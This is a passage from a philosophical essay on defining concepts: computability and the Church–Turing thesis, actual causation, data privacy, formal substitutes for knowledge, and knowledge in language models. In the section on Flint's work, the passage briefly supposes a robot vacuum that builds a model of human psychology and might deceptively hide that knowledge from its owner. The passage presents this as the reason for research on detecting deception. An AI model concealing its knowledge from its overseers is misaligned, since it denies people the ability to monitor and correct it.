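- **Observation.** The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
- **States of mind.** The person needs only finitely many, since with infinitely many some would be too similar to keep separate.
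- **Change.** A simple step alters at most one symbol, on a square the person is looking at. Larger changes are series of such steps.
- **Movement.** The person's attention moves only a limited distance in one step.

The person's next step depends only on the symbols in view and the current state of mind, so Turing could describe a machine that does the same work. It has one internal configuration for each state of mind, it scans the squares the person would observe, and a finite table determines each move. He argued that a simpler machine, which scans one square at a time, can produce the same results. Logicians now call this simpler machine a Turing machine.

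A very small Turing machine can determine whether the number of strokes in a row is even or odd. It starts at the left end in the configuration "even".

| Configuration | Symbol scanned | Action | Next configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Stroke | Move right | Odd |
| Odd | Stroke | Move right | Even |
| Even | Blank | Print E | Stop |
| Odd | Blank | Print O | Stop |

"State of mind" is the vaguest term in this analysis, and Turing offered a way to do without it. Suppose the person does only one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets everything, so they have to leave a note explaining how to continue. The note replaces the state of mind, and it is made of symbols, like the rest of the written work.

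Kurt Gödel, who had praised Turing's definition, later objected that a mind keeps developing, so the number of its states might grow without limit. Stephen Kleene replied that an algorithm is something one mathematician can explain completely to another before either uses it. Nobody could explain, in a finite conversation, a procedure that depends on states of mind they haven't yet had. This is a good reply because Hilbert had asked for a method, and a method that nobody can communicate would not have answered him.

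Turing used this definition to answer Hilbert. He first proved, using the diagonal argument, that no machine can determine for every machine whether that machine will ever print a 0. He then showed how to write, for any machine, a formula of first-order logic that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a 0. A general method for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore decide which machines print a 0. If Turing machines can carry out every effective method, no such method exists. Alonzo Church had reached the same result independently and published it a few months earlier. Hilbert and Ackermann removed their optimistic sentence from the 1938 edition of their book.

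### Three definitions and one set of functions

Church, without referring to machines, proposed to define the effectively calculable functions as either the recursive functions or the λ-definable functions, whose values people obtain by repeated substitution in formulas. He and Kleene proved that these two classes are the same. When Turing learned of Church's work, he added an appendix proving that his machines compute exactly the λ-definable functions. To prove that one system can compute whatever another can, a mathematician shows how to carry out each step of the second system within the first. Similar proofs now cover many other systems, including most programming languages.

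The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that this class contains every function a person can compute by an effective method. The converse is easy to show, because a Turing machine's table is a set of instructions that a person can follow by rote.

Agreement between such different definitions is impressive, but it doesn't prove the thesis. Primitive recursion also has an equivalent definition that looks very different: the primitive recursive functions are exactly those computed by programs in which the number of repetitions of every loop is fixed before the loop begins. Both definitions are too narrow to cover all computable functions, and for the same reason.

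Church reported in 1935 that Gödel regarded Church's definition as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", although it picks out exactly the same functions as Turing's. One of Church's arguments assumed that each basic step of a calculation is recursive, and critics have called this circular. Turing instead explained why the steps have to be simple, and Gödel then accepted the result. Emil Post, who had independently devised something very like Turing's machines, wanted to treat Church's proposal as a working hypothesis, and complained that calling it a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

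Several people have since tried to find a counterexample. László Kalmár suggested that a function could count as effectively calculable even if each input needed a different method. Selmer Bringsjord has argued that people can effectively decide whether a story is interesting, though no Turing machine can. The logician Peter Smith (2007), in *Church’s Thesis after 70 Years*, replies that "effective" is a technical term. Even if people can recognize an interesting story, they may not do it by following step-by-step instructions. Defenders of the thesis did not add this requirement to escape the counterexample, since Hilbert had already asked for a single method that works by rote.

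### Squeezing

The failure to find a counterexample is good evidence, but the logician Georg Kreisel devised a kind of argument that can do better. It starts with a precise sufficient condition and a precise necessary condition for an informal concept, which are often easy to find. *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (Peter Smith, 2010) gives the example of height: anyone over seven foot six is tall, and anyone tall is over four foot six. Plenty of people are between those heights, so the two conditions don't settle who is tall. But if a mathematician can prove that everything meeting the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one, then both conditions pick out the same things, and the informal concept must apply to exactly those things.

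Kreisel's own example was logical validity. Informally, an argument is valid in virtue of its form if no reinterpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. This definition is vague because it doesn't settle what sorts of objects a reinterpretation may use. But if an argument has a proof in a standard system of first-order logic, it is certainly valid. And if it is valid, no reinterpretation about whole numbers makes its premises true and its conclusion false. A well-known theorem shows that any first-order argument without a counterexample in the whole numbers has a proof, so a first-order argument is informally valid exactly when it has a proof.

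For computability, the argument that Smith develops has three premises:

1. Every recursive function is effectively computable.
2. Every effectively computable function is KU-computable.
3. Every KU-computable function is recursive.

Hardly anyone disputes the first, since a person can follow the instructions for a recursive function by rote. The second needs a condition broad enough that every effective method must meet it. Smith thinks Turing's machines are too restrictive, because their tape has a fixed shape, whereas people who calculate by hand insert extra pages and throw old ones away. In the 1950s Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii, after whom "KU" is named, described a much more flexible kind of procedure.

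A KU procedure works on a network of cells instead of a tape. Each cell holds one of finitely many symbols and has links to a limited number of others. At each step, the procedure may replace one patch of the network with a different patch, including new cells and new links, and then move to another patch nearby. Each procedure has a limit on the size of the patches and on how far it can move, but the limit can be as large as one likes, so a single step could rewrite a patch the size of a galaxy. Such a step is not simple, but the second premise requires only that KU procedures leave nothing out.

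Someone who rejects the second premise has to describe an effective method that breaks one of these limits. It might use infinitely many basic symbols, or make ever larger changes in a single step. Smith answers that a person with fixed, finite abilities couldn't carry out such a method by rote.

The third premise is a theorem. Everything in a KU procedure is finite, so a single number can represent the whole network at any stage. The function that gives this number after j steps is primitive recursive. To find the procedure's result, one searches for the first step at which it has stopped and decodes the number there. This unbounded search is the only part of the calculation that goes beyond primitive recursion.

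Smith considers this a proof of the thesis, though only a minority of logicians agree. It has an informal premise, but mathematicians accept other proofs with informal premises, such as the diagonal proof that some computable functions are not primitive recursive. Even someone who doesn't call it a proof now has a specific claim to examine, instead of having to wonder whether a counterexample might turn up.

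### Axioms for computation

Gödel had suggested to Church that one might state the generally accepted properties of effective calculability as axioms and see what followed. Wilfried Sieg did this for Turing's analysis. He reduces Turing's limits on a person calculating to two principles: the person can immediately recognize only a bounded number of symbol configurations, and can change only the ones they immediately recognize. In the formal version, each state of a calculation contains exactly one largest region that matches a pattern from a finite list. A fixed operation changes that region and leaves everything else as it was. Sieg proves that a Turing machine can compute whatever such a system computes. Some critics object that Sieg represents states as finite sets built up from basic elements, which may not be general enough to describe every effective calculation faithfully.

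Yuri Gurevich started from algorithms in general. According to Boker and Dershowitz, Gurevich proposed three postulates for algorithms that proceed one step at a time:

- An algorithm consists of states and a rule that leads from each state to the next.
- The states are mathematical structures described in one finite vocabulary, and the rule depends only on their structure.
- Only a limited number of terms in that vocabulary affect each step.

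These postulates don't exclude uncomputable functions, because they place no limit on the basic operations. An algorithm could satisfy all three and still have a built-in operation that correctly determines whether any given machine ever prints a 0. In 2008 Dershowitz and Gurevich therefore added a condition on what an algorithm may start with, and proved the Church–Turing thesis from all four. But their condition uses the notion of a recursive function, which makes it partly circular. Boker and Dershowitz had proposed a different fourth postulate in 2005, under which an algorithm starts with only finite data, apart from a representation of the objects it works on. They later proved that the two versions lead to the same notion of effectiveness.

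Critics say that such proofs only shift the question to whether the postulates are true of every effective method. That is correct, but the same is true of any proof from axioms. The postulates are more specific than the thesis, and it is easier to judge whether a method may start with an infinite amount of information than whether every computable function is recursive.

### Numerals and numbers

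Rescorla (2007), in *Church’s Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, raises a different charge of circularity. A Turing machine works on strings of symbols, not on numbers. It computes a function of numbers only relative to a notation, which determines what number each string stands for.

Some problems that no Turing machine can solve in an ordinary notation become trivial in a strange enough one. One is determining whether any given Turing machine ever prints a 0. Suppose every Turing machine has a number, and let X be the set of numbers of the machines that do. Let the rows with an even number of strokes stand for the members of X in increasing order, and those with an odd number stand for all the other numbers in increasing order. A machine can then determine whether a number is in X by checking whether its numeral has an even number of strokes, as the four-line machine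 above does.

Nobody could use this notation, because a person who saw six strokes would have to find the fourth smallest member of X, and no effective method does that. Requiring a notation that people can read by an effective method would make the definition circular, since it would define a computable function in terms of a computable notation. Choosing one ordinary notation instead, such as rows of strokes, picks out the right functions. But Rescorla objects that people have also computed with Roman numerals and in the Babylonians' base 60, so a definition tied to one notation doesn't capture what all these calculations have in common.

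Boker and Dershowitz reply that an acceptable notation must leave all the recursive functions computable. In the strange notation, even adding one is not computable. Suppose a machine could turn the numeral for any number into the numeral for the next. Another machine could then start from the numeral for 0, apply the first machine n times, and check whether the result has an even number of strokes. It would then have determined whether n is in X, which no machine can do for every n. So it is enough to require that a machine can count in the notation, which can be stated in terms of only machines and adding one.

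That removes the circularity, though Rescorla could still ask why counting should be part of the meaning of "computable". The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that Turing captured the concept's meaning, and doesn't threaten the claim that he correctly identified which functions are computable. Rescorla accepts the Church–Turing thesis and concedes that Turing may well have analysed what it is to compute with strings of symbols.

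### Whether the concept was there to be found

There may also have been no definite concept for Turing to define. In 1945 Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for concepts whose established use leaves some possible cases undecided. For example, the established use of "mother" didn't settle which woman was the mother once technology allowed one to provide the egg and another to carry the child. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, argues that mathematical concepts can have open texture too.

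Shapiro takes an example from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Leonhard Euler observed that if a polyhedron has V corners, E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame with sloping faces has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Some mathematicians concluded that Euler was wrong, and others that a picture frame isn't a polyhedron. In Shapiro's view, earlier usage didn't determine whether the frame counted as a polyhedron, so mathematicians had to decide.

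Shapiro thinks that computability was similar in the early 1930s. Nobody had settled whether a computable function had to be one people could compute in practice. People could not compute the Ackermann function in practice, since even for the inputs 5 and 5 the calculation would need more particles than the universe contains. It was also unsettled how to treat partial functions, which have no value for some inputs. On the usual definition, a method may run forever on those inputs. Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley object that a function is computable only if the method also registers that there is no value. Shapiro thinks that the usual definition won because it was fruitful, and that there is no sharp answer to whether "computable" meant the same before and after its adoption.

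Smith had already responded to an earlier version of this argument by distinguishing three concepts. The first is the everyday idea of what somebody or something can compute. The second is effective computability, which ignores limits of time and paper but still requires simple steps. The third is computability by a Turing machine. Smith agrees that people could have made different choices in getting from the everyday idea to effective computability. But once they had chosen effective computability, they had no further choice about which functions it applied to. Smith makes the same point about validity in *Squeezing arguments* (2010), since the squeezing argument for validity works only after some informal tidying.

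This seems the best account of what happened, but it weakens the contrast with knowledge. Logicians first refined the everyday concept of computability, and the Church–Turing thesis defines the refined version. It would have counterexamples as a definition of the everyday word "computable". Most philosophers who tried to define knowledge wanted to define the everyday concept, and they let verdicts on cases refute their definitions.

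Turing's definition departs from the everyday idea of computability by allowing unlimited time and paper, but this does not weaken the proofs people needed it for. If no method can solve a problem with unlimited time and paper, none can solve it with limited amounts. Someone who thinks "computable" should mean "computable in practice" can therefore still rely on Turing's proofs that certain problems are uncomputable.

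### Functions and algorithms

The success is also limited, because the Church–Turing thesis concerns which functions people can compute, not how they compute them. A clerk who adds a column of figures from the top down computes the same function as one who adds it from the bottom up. No agreed definition of "algorithm" settles whether they use the same algorithm. Gurevich's postulates cover algorithms that take one step at a time, but computer scientists also use the word for procedures that run in parallel or interact with their surroundings. Gurevich thinks no definition can capture algorithms in the most general sense.

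Logicians could leave this unsettled because Hilbert's problem required them to know only what results algorithms can produce, and very different ideas of an algorithm lead to the same set of functions. So even computability, which has a firm definition, depends on the closely related concept of an algorithm, which doesn't.

### Five tests

The histories of the two concepts suggest five tests for a proposed definition:

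1. **Independent definitions agree on cases.** The agreement counts for more if the definitions start from different ideas.
2. **The search for counterexamples runs dry.** People must really have looked, and defenders must not dismiss each new case by changing what they meant.
3. **An agreed sufficient condition and an agreed necessary condition can be shown to coincide.** This is the strongest test, because it leaves no room for a case that nobody has thought of.
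4. **The conditions avoid the concept itself and equally unclear terms.** Otherwise people have to judge whether the concept applies before they can apply the definition.
5. **Useful results rest on the definition and hold.** A mistake in the definition would then probably have caused trouble elsewhere.

These tests rest on only one success and one failure, and a definition can pass them to varying degrees. Primitive recursion would have done well on the first and fourth tests, but it was still too narrow. The table's verdicts on computability apply to the refined concept, effective computability.

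| Test | Computability | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | Passes. Recursive functions, λ-definable functions and Turing machines give the same set. | Fails. Sensitivity, safety and apt belief give different verdicts on fake barns. |
| 2. Counterexamples | Passes. No proposed counterexample has won general acceptance since 1936. | Fails. Every well-known definition has met new ones. |
| 3. Coinciding conditions | Passes, if every effective method is a KU procedure. | Fails. True belief is widely agreed to be necessary, but it includes lucky guesses, and no agreed sufficient condition matches it. |
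| 4. Clear terms | Mostly passes. Turing's limits concern symbols, squares and distances, but the choice of notation is disputed. | Mostly fails. "Appropriate", "relevant" and "nearby" are hard to apply without first deciding who knows. |
| 5. Useful results | Passes. The answer to Hilbert's problem rests on it, as does the theory of what computers can't do. | Mostly fails. Fitch's theorem, for example, needs only a few principles about knowledge, not a definition. |

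## Causation, privacy and formal substitutes for knowledge

Some concepts have been defined more successfully than knowledge but less successfully than computability. Computer scientists and philosophers have spent decades trying to define when one event causes another, with results much like those for knowledge. Definitions of data privacy also failed repeatedly until researchers narrowed the concept. Even knowledge has precise substitutes that work well for particular purposes.

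### What caused this event

Philosophers use "actual causation" for the causal relation between particular events, as in "David's smoking caused his cancer", as opposed to general claims like "Smoking causes lung cancer". Courts often test for it by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. This but-for test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same harm. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead, so her throw doesn't count as a cause under the test, although it obviously broke the bottle.

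Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, reviews two definitions that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001 and 2005, and adds a third. All of them describe a situation with variables and equations. In the rock story the equations are:

- Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

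The 2001 definition applies the but-for test after changing some of the other variables. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters if and only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause. But supposing that Suzy doesn't throw would make Billy's throw a cause too. Halpern and Pearl therefore required that, with the supposed cause in place, the effect still occur when any of the remaining variables go back to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because his rock didn't actually hit the bottle. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle survives even though he threw.

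In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the 2001 definition. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot. C loads and shoots his own gun, and a prisoner dies. A's loading plainly didn't cause the death. But if B had shot and C hadn't, the prisoner would have died only if A had loaded the gun, so the definition counts A's loading as a cause. The 2005 version requires the effect to occur even if only some of these changes are made. If only C's action changes, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

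In a counterexample that soon followed, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, puts in an antidote, and the man survives. The 2005 definition counts the antidote as a cause of his survival, because it would have saved him if there had been poison. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that causation must involve more than the equations, and added a theory of what normally happens. The 2015 definition handles the antidote more simply, by allowing other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. Suzy's throw is still a cause, because if we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle survives without her throw. The antidote isn't a cause by itself, because there was no poison and the man would have survived without it.

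In *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, Rosenberg and Glymour give a counterexample to the 2015 definition. A gang leader orders his followers to join him in a murder. They always obey, everyone shoots at once, and either the leader's shot or the followers' shots alone would have killed the victim. If the leader hadn't acted, nobody would have, so he is a cause. But as long as he shoots, the victim dies whether or not the followers shoot, and holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change that. Under this definition, the followers are therefore not even part of a cause, a result Rosenberg and Glymour call "morally intolerable".

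The same equations can also describe a machine in which one faulty component sets off another. Rosenberg and Glymour think the definition gives the right result for the machine, because a mechanic should replace the first component. If they are right about both examples, no definition based only on these equations can be correct for both.

The table shows how the definitions classify five supposed causes.

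| Supposed cause | But-for test | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loading the gun that B didn't fire | No | Yes | No | No |
| An antidote when there was no poison | No | Yes | Yes | Only part of a cause |
| Lightning, when an arsonist's match would also have burned the forest | No | Yes | Yes | Only part of a cause |
| The followers' shots | No | Yes | Yes | No |

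The 2015 revision thus fixed the antidote case but lost the followers, whom both earlier versions had counted as causes.

Halpern often deals with a bad verdict by adding variables that describe how the effect came about. This would work for the followers if we added variables for whether the leader alone shot, the followers alone shot, or both did, and let the victim die if any of the three is true. If we hold the first two at "no" and suppose that the followers didn't shoot, the third becomes "no" and the victim lives, so the followers' shots are a cause. Halpern argues that including such variables is right when we care about the mechanism. But allowing them makes the definition much harder to test, since someone who knows which verdict they want can often find variables that produce it. Unless considerations of normality restrict the choice, adding variables can switch a verdict between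 yes and no any number of times.

Adding a normality condition creates further problems. Rosenberg and Glymour describe several versions of the condition in Halpern's book, each meant to deal with a counterexample to the one before. Under the first version, only situations at least as normal as what actually happened count. Suzy's throw is a cause only because of an imagined situation in which Billy, who never misses, throws at an intact bottle and misses. If that situation is less normal than what actually happened, her throw is no longer a cause.

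Clark Glymour and colleagues had argued in *Actual Causation* (2010) that philosophers can't settle the matter by trading small examples like these. An effect can depend on two yes-or-no causes in 16 ways. With five causes there are 2³² ways, or more than four billion, without counting intermediate events. The published examples are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and larger examples bring new puzzles. In one of theirs, five people on a ranch vote under a complicated rule. Under the 2015 definition only one of two voters is a cause, but Halpern's own intuition is that both are. Glymour and colleagues also doubt that philosophers' intuitions about such cases have any special authority. They conclude only that this method won't find a correct definition, not that none exists. Turing argued from the limits of anyone who calculates by rote rather than from a sample of calculations.

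Actual causation does only a little better than knowledge on the five tests from the last section. Halpern proved that the three definitions agree on every but-for cause, and that whatever is part of a cause on the 2015 definition is a cause on both earlier ones. But the cases of Suzy, the followers and the antidote all fall between the but-for test and the broadest definition, so nothing like a squeezing argument is available. The definitions do better on clear terms, at least until normality is brought in, and programmers have used them to trace software errors. Halpern sees no way to argue convincingly that any definition is the right one, and thinks the most one can do is show that it is useful. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) calls the Halpern–Pearl definition perhaps the most prominent one today, and extends it to causes and effects that the original can't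 handle, such as beliefs. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), the cycle of proposals and counterexamples continues, and some philosophers now argue that there are several kinds of actual causation.

### Privacy of data

In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency gave researchers hospital data on state employees with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge and compared it with the hospital data by date of birth, sex and postal code. Only one voter matched the record of the state's governor, William Weld, so Sweeney could read his diagnoses.

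Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed k-anonymity, which requires at least k records to share each combination of such identifying details. A publisher can meet this requirement by, for example, replacing exact ages with ranges. But suppose your neighbour is 34, and all ten records for people in their thirties in your area list cancer. You can't tell which record is his, but you know he has cancer.

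In 2006 Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues therefore proposed l-diversity, which requires each group of matching records to contain at least l well-represented values of the sensitive detail. Ninghui Li and colleagues pointed out the next year that these values can be different and still reveal something sensitive. If the diagnoses in your neighbour's group are gastritis, a stomach ulcer and stomach cancer, anyone who finds his group learns that he has a stomach disease. Their condition, t-closeness, requires the distribution of the sensitive detail in each group to differ from its distribution in the whole table by at most t.

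Even t-closeness does not protect someone who appears in two tables. Suppose one hospital's table contains equal numbers of flu, asthma and diabetes patients, and another's contains equal numbers of diabetes, migraine and anaemia patients. Suppose also that every group in each table has the same proportions as the whole table, so both tables satisfy t-closeness perfectly. If you know that your neighbour went to both hospitals for the same illness, you still know it was diabetes. Srivatsava Ganta and colleagues described attacks of this kind in 2008.

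So far the story is much like that of Gettier's successors, with each definition excluding the last attack and falling to the next. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith had already proposed a different sort of definition in 2006, now called differential privacy. It is a condition on the method that produces the published results, not on the results themselves. A randomized method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

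Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 0, one person's record doesn't affect the probability of any result, so the results can't depend on anyone's data and are useless. If ε is small but positive, one person's record can change the probabilities only slightly.

A survey technique from the 1960s called randomized response meets the condition. To answer an embarrassing question, such as whether you have ever shoplifted, you secretly flip a coin. You answer truthfully if it lands heads, and otherwise flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A shoplifter then says "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that you had shoplifted should raise that only to 25% after hearing you say "yes".

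The survey still gives useful results. If a fraction p of people have shoplifted, the expected fraction of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 350 of 1,000 people say "yes", the best estimate of p is 20%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

The inequality limits what anyone can learn from a person's participation, whatever else they know and however much computing power they have. Repeated releases weaken privacy, but at a rate the publisher can calculate in advance. If you answer the shoplifting question twice with new coin flips, the largest possible ratio is 3 × 3 = 9, so the values of ε add up. Two "yes" answers would raise the 10% to 50%.

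Differential privacy guarantees less than people originally asked for. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Dwork showed that no useful database can guarantee this. If you know that a woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, you can work out her height from a survey that publishes the average, even if she wasn't surveyed. Differential privacy doesn't protect against this sort of harm, because the survey would have revealed the same thing without her record. Similarly, if a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge smokers more whether or not they took part.

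The definition leaves out much of what people call privacy. It doesn't cover someone looking through your window, or whether a company should have collected your data at all. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit its context. On her account, a patient loses no privacy by telling her doctor about an illness, but she does if the doctor tells her employer. The protection may also be weak when one person's data reveal a lot about others, as genetic data do about relatives. The definition also sets no limit on ε. The US Census Bureau used a slightly relaxed version for its 2020 redistricting data, with a total ε of 19.61, which allows a ratio of more than 300 million. The actual loss of privacy is probably far smaller than this worst case, but the inequality alone doesn't guarantee that.

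Differential privacy has many counterexamples as a definition of privacy in general, but it does well on most of the five tests as a definition of what a person risks by adding a record to a statistical database. Its terms are clear, its theorems hold, and one can restate it as a limit on how much an observer's odds may change. However, nobody has a squeezing argument for it, and researchers use several relaxed versions, so even this narrower concept is less settled than computability.

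### Knowing what one cannot rule out

Epistemic logic, which Jaakko Hintikka developed in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), treats knowledge in a similarly selective way. On the standard definition, an agent knows p if p is true in every possible state that the agent can't rule out. Suppose Ann and Bob each draw one of three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and the remaining card stays face down. Ann has card 1, so she can't rule out the state where Bob has 2 or the state where he has 3. She knows that he doesn't have 1, because that is true in both states, but she doesn't know that he has 2. She also knows that Bob doesn't know her card, because in either state he can rule out only his own.

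The definition gives the usual verdict on Gettier's first case, that Smith lacks knowledge, if Smith can't rule out that Jones will get the job and has nine coins in his pocket. But in that sense people can rule out very little. Requiring them to rule out only the relevant possibilities brings back "relevant", the word that caused trouble for Goldman.

The difficulty disappears in a computer network, because an engineer can list the system's possible states. A computer knows a fact if the fact holds in every state in which its memory would have the same contents. Halpern and Yoram Moses used this definition to prove that two computers whose messages may get lost never attain common knowledge of anything new, however many messages arrive. Common knowledge of a fact requires that both computers know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

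This approach has a problem called logical omniscience. If p is true in every state that Ann can't rule out, so is everything that follows from p. Ann therefore knows every logical consequence of what she knows, including every theorem of mathematics. If someone shows her the product of two large primes, she also knows the primes, since no other pair of primes has that product. People obviously don't have this kind of knowledge, and much of internet security depends on computers being unable to work out the primes either.

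### Proving that one knows a secret

Cryptographers needed a definition of knowledge under which a person can know the product of two primes without knowing the primes. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff began this work in the 1980s, and in 1992 Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich gave a careful definition of a proof of knowledge. Roughly, a party that can convince a verifier counts as knowing the secret if an efficient procedure, called an extractor, could recover the secret by interacting with that party's program. The extractor may run the program, rewind it to an earlier point and run it again with a different question.

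Claus Schnorr's identification scheme shows how this works. With toy numbers, the secret is x = 7, and the public key is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to get from the public key back to x. The scheme has three steps:

1. The prover picks a random number r, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
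2. The verifier sends a random challenge c, say 3.
3. The prover sends s = r + cx, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Here 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, so s = 3.

The verifier checks that 2ˢ and 16 × 13ᶜ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 8, so the answer is correct.

If we rewind the prover to the moment after it sent 16 and send the challenge 5 instead, it answers 6, because 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which leaves 6 when divided by 11. Both answers use the same r, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves 2x = 3. The solution is x = 7, since 2 × 7 = 14, which leaves 3 when divided by 11. Anyone who can answer two different challenges after the same first message therefore has enough information to compute the secret. A real verifier can't rewind the prover. A verifier who picks challenges at random learns nothing about x, because the verifier could have made up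 equally convincing conversations alone by choosing c and s first.

This definition differs from the everyday concept of knowledge in ways that would bother an epistemologist. It counts someone as knowing a secret if they guessed it by luck, or if they haven't worked it out but easily could. Cryptographers don't mind, because a thief who guesses your password can empty your account just as well as one who stole it. The definition also applies only to secrets that a computer can check, so it can't be used to decide whether Smith knows who will get the job.

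### Knowledge as a physical pattern

The alignment researcher Alex Flint wanted something much more general. Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, asks what it means, in terms of physics, for knowledge to build up in a region of a closed system. In a discussion under *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint explains that the practical purpose is to detect deception. If a robot vacuum cleaner were building a sophisticated model of human psychology, its owner might want to switch it off before it acted on the model. The owner couldn't rely on asking it, because a deceptive machine might hide what it knew. A physical definition might allow people to look for that knowledge inside the machine instead.

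Flint tried four definitions and rejected each because of a counterexample:

- **Resemblance.** Knowledge accumulates in a region that comes to look more like its surroundings. But a map stored in a computer as zeros and ones doesn't look like a coastline.
- **Mutual information.** Knowledge accumulates as the region's state carries more information about its surroundings. But light that bounces off nearby objects leaves microscopic traces in a rock, so the rock would know a great deal.
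- **Mutual information with digital states.** This counts only information in stable, higher-level states such as a computer's bits, which excludes the rock. But a video camera that records all day would then know more than a person.
- **Effect on action.** Knowledge accumulates as a system's actions become more finely adjusted to its particular surroundings.

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tests for the last of these by imagining that the world is frozen just as a self-driving go-kart enters a right-hand turn, and that the turn is replaced with a left-hand one. A go-kart that has been planning for the right turn will now do worse than if it had approached the left turn normally. One that drives straight until it bumps into a wall will do no worse, even if it has recorded everything on a hard drive. The definition therefore separates a useful model from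 mere data. But suppose a ship's crew map a coastline, and the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, so on this definition there was no knowledge aboard. Flint finds that strange. The example matters because the owner of the vacuum cleaner wants a warning before the machine acts.

Some readers defended the rejected definitions. One argued that mutual information is basically right and that the rock, considered as a quantum object, does contain knowledge of human affairs. This view is consistent, but it wouldn't help Flint, who needs to distinguish a vacuum cleaner that understands people from one that has merely filmed them. Mutual information worked for Wentworth's radio leak because the engineer wanted it to be zero, and there can be no knowledge without information, though high mutual information doesn't guarantee knowledge.

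The cryptographers' approach would count the sunken map as knowledge, since someone who had boarded the ship could have read the coastline from it. But it might also count the camera's recordings, if an efficient program could work out human psychology from them. Cryptographers avoid such questions by specifying in advance what the secret is and how the extractor may interact with the prover. Flint couldn't specify either, because the aim was to find out what an unfamiliar system had learned.

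### What language models know

Researchers who study language models usually have a particular fact in mind, which makes their task easier than Flint's. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) found that most of these researchers count a model as knowing a fact if it correctly fills in a blank, as in "The capital of Germany is __". But a model may answer correctly and then contradict itself when someone rewords the question. Fierro and colleagues adapted five definitions from philosophy and asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how much they agreed with each.

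| Definition | What the model must do | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | Be confident of the fact and everything that follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | Be confident of the fact, with an explanation or source to support it | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Primitive knowledge | Have the fact in its "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
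| Intellectual virtue | Be confident of the fact only because it aims at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful belief | Probably be right about the fact and about relevant facts that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The low scores for primitive knowledge are weak evidence about Williamson's view, because he doesn't think of knowledge as a store of facts. The most popular definition is also the hardest to apply, because nobody has a test for whether a model aims at truth, as Fierro and colleagues admit.

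Fierro and colleagues tried some of the definitions on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It answered that platypuses are mammals and that platypuses lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. These beliefs are inconsistent, so on the first definition the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. On the second it does, because it gave a sound step-by-step explanation when asked for one. It also counts as knowing this on the last definition, since mammals mostly don't lay eggs. The first definition comes close to requiring logical omniscience. The last avoids this only by using the word "relevant", which they admit is ambiguous.

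A model could misunderstand the word "know" and still know many facts. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested fifteen models, all now long superseded, on 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. When a user stated a false belief and asked "Do I believe that?", the models correctly answered yes only 54.4% of the time. They often disputed the belief instead. The models also didn't reliably recognize that what someone knows must be true.

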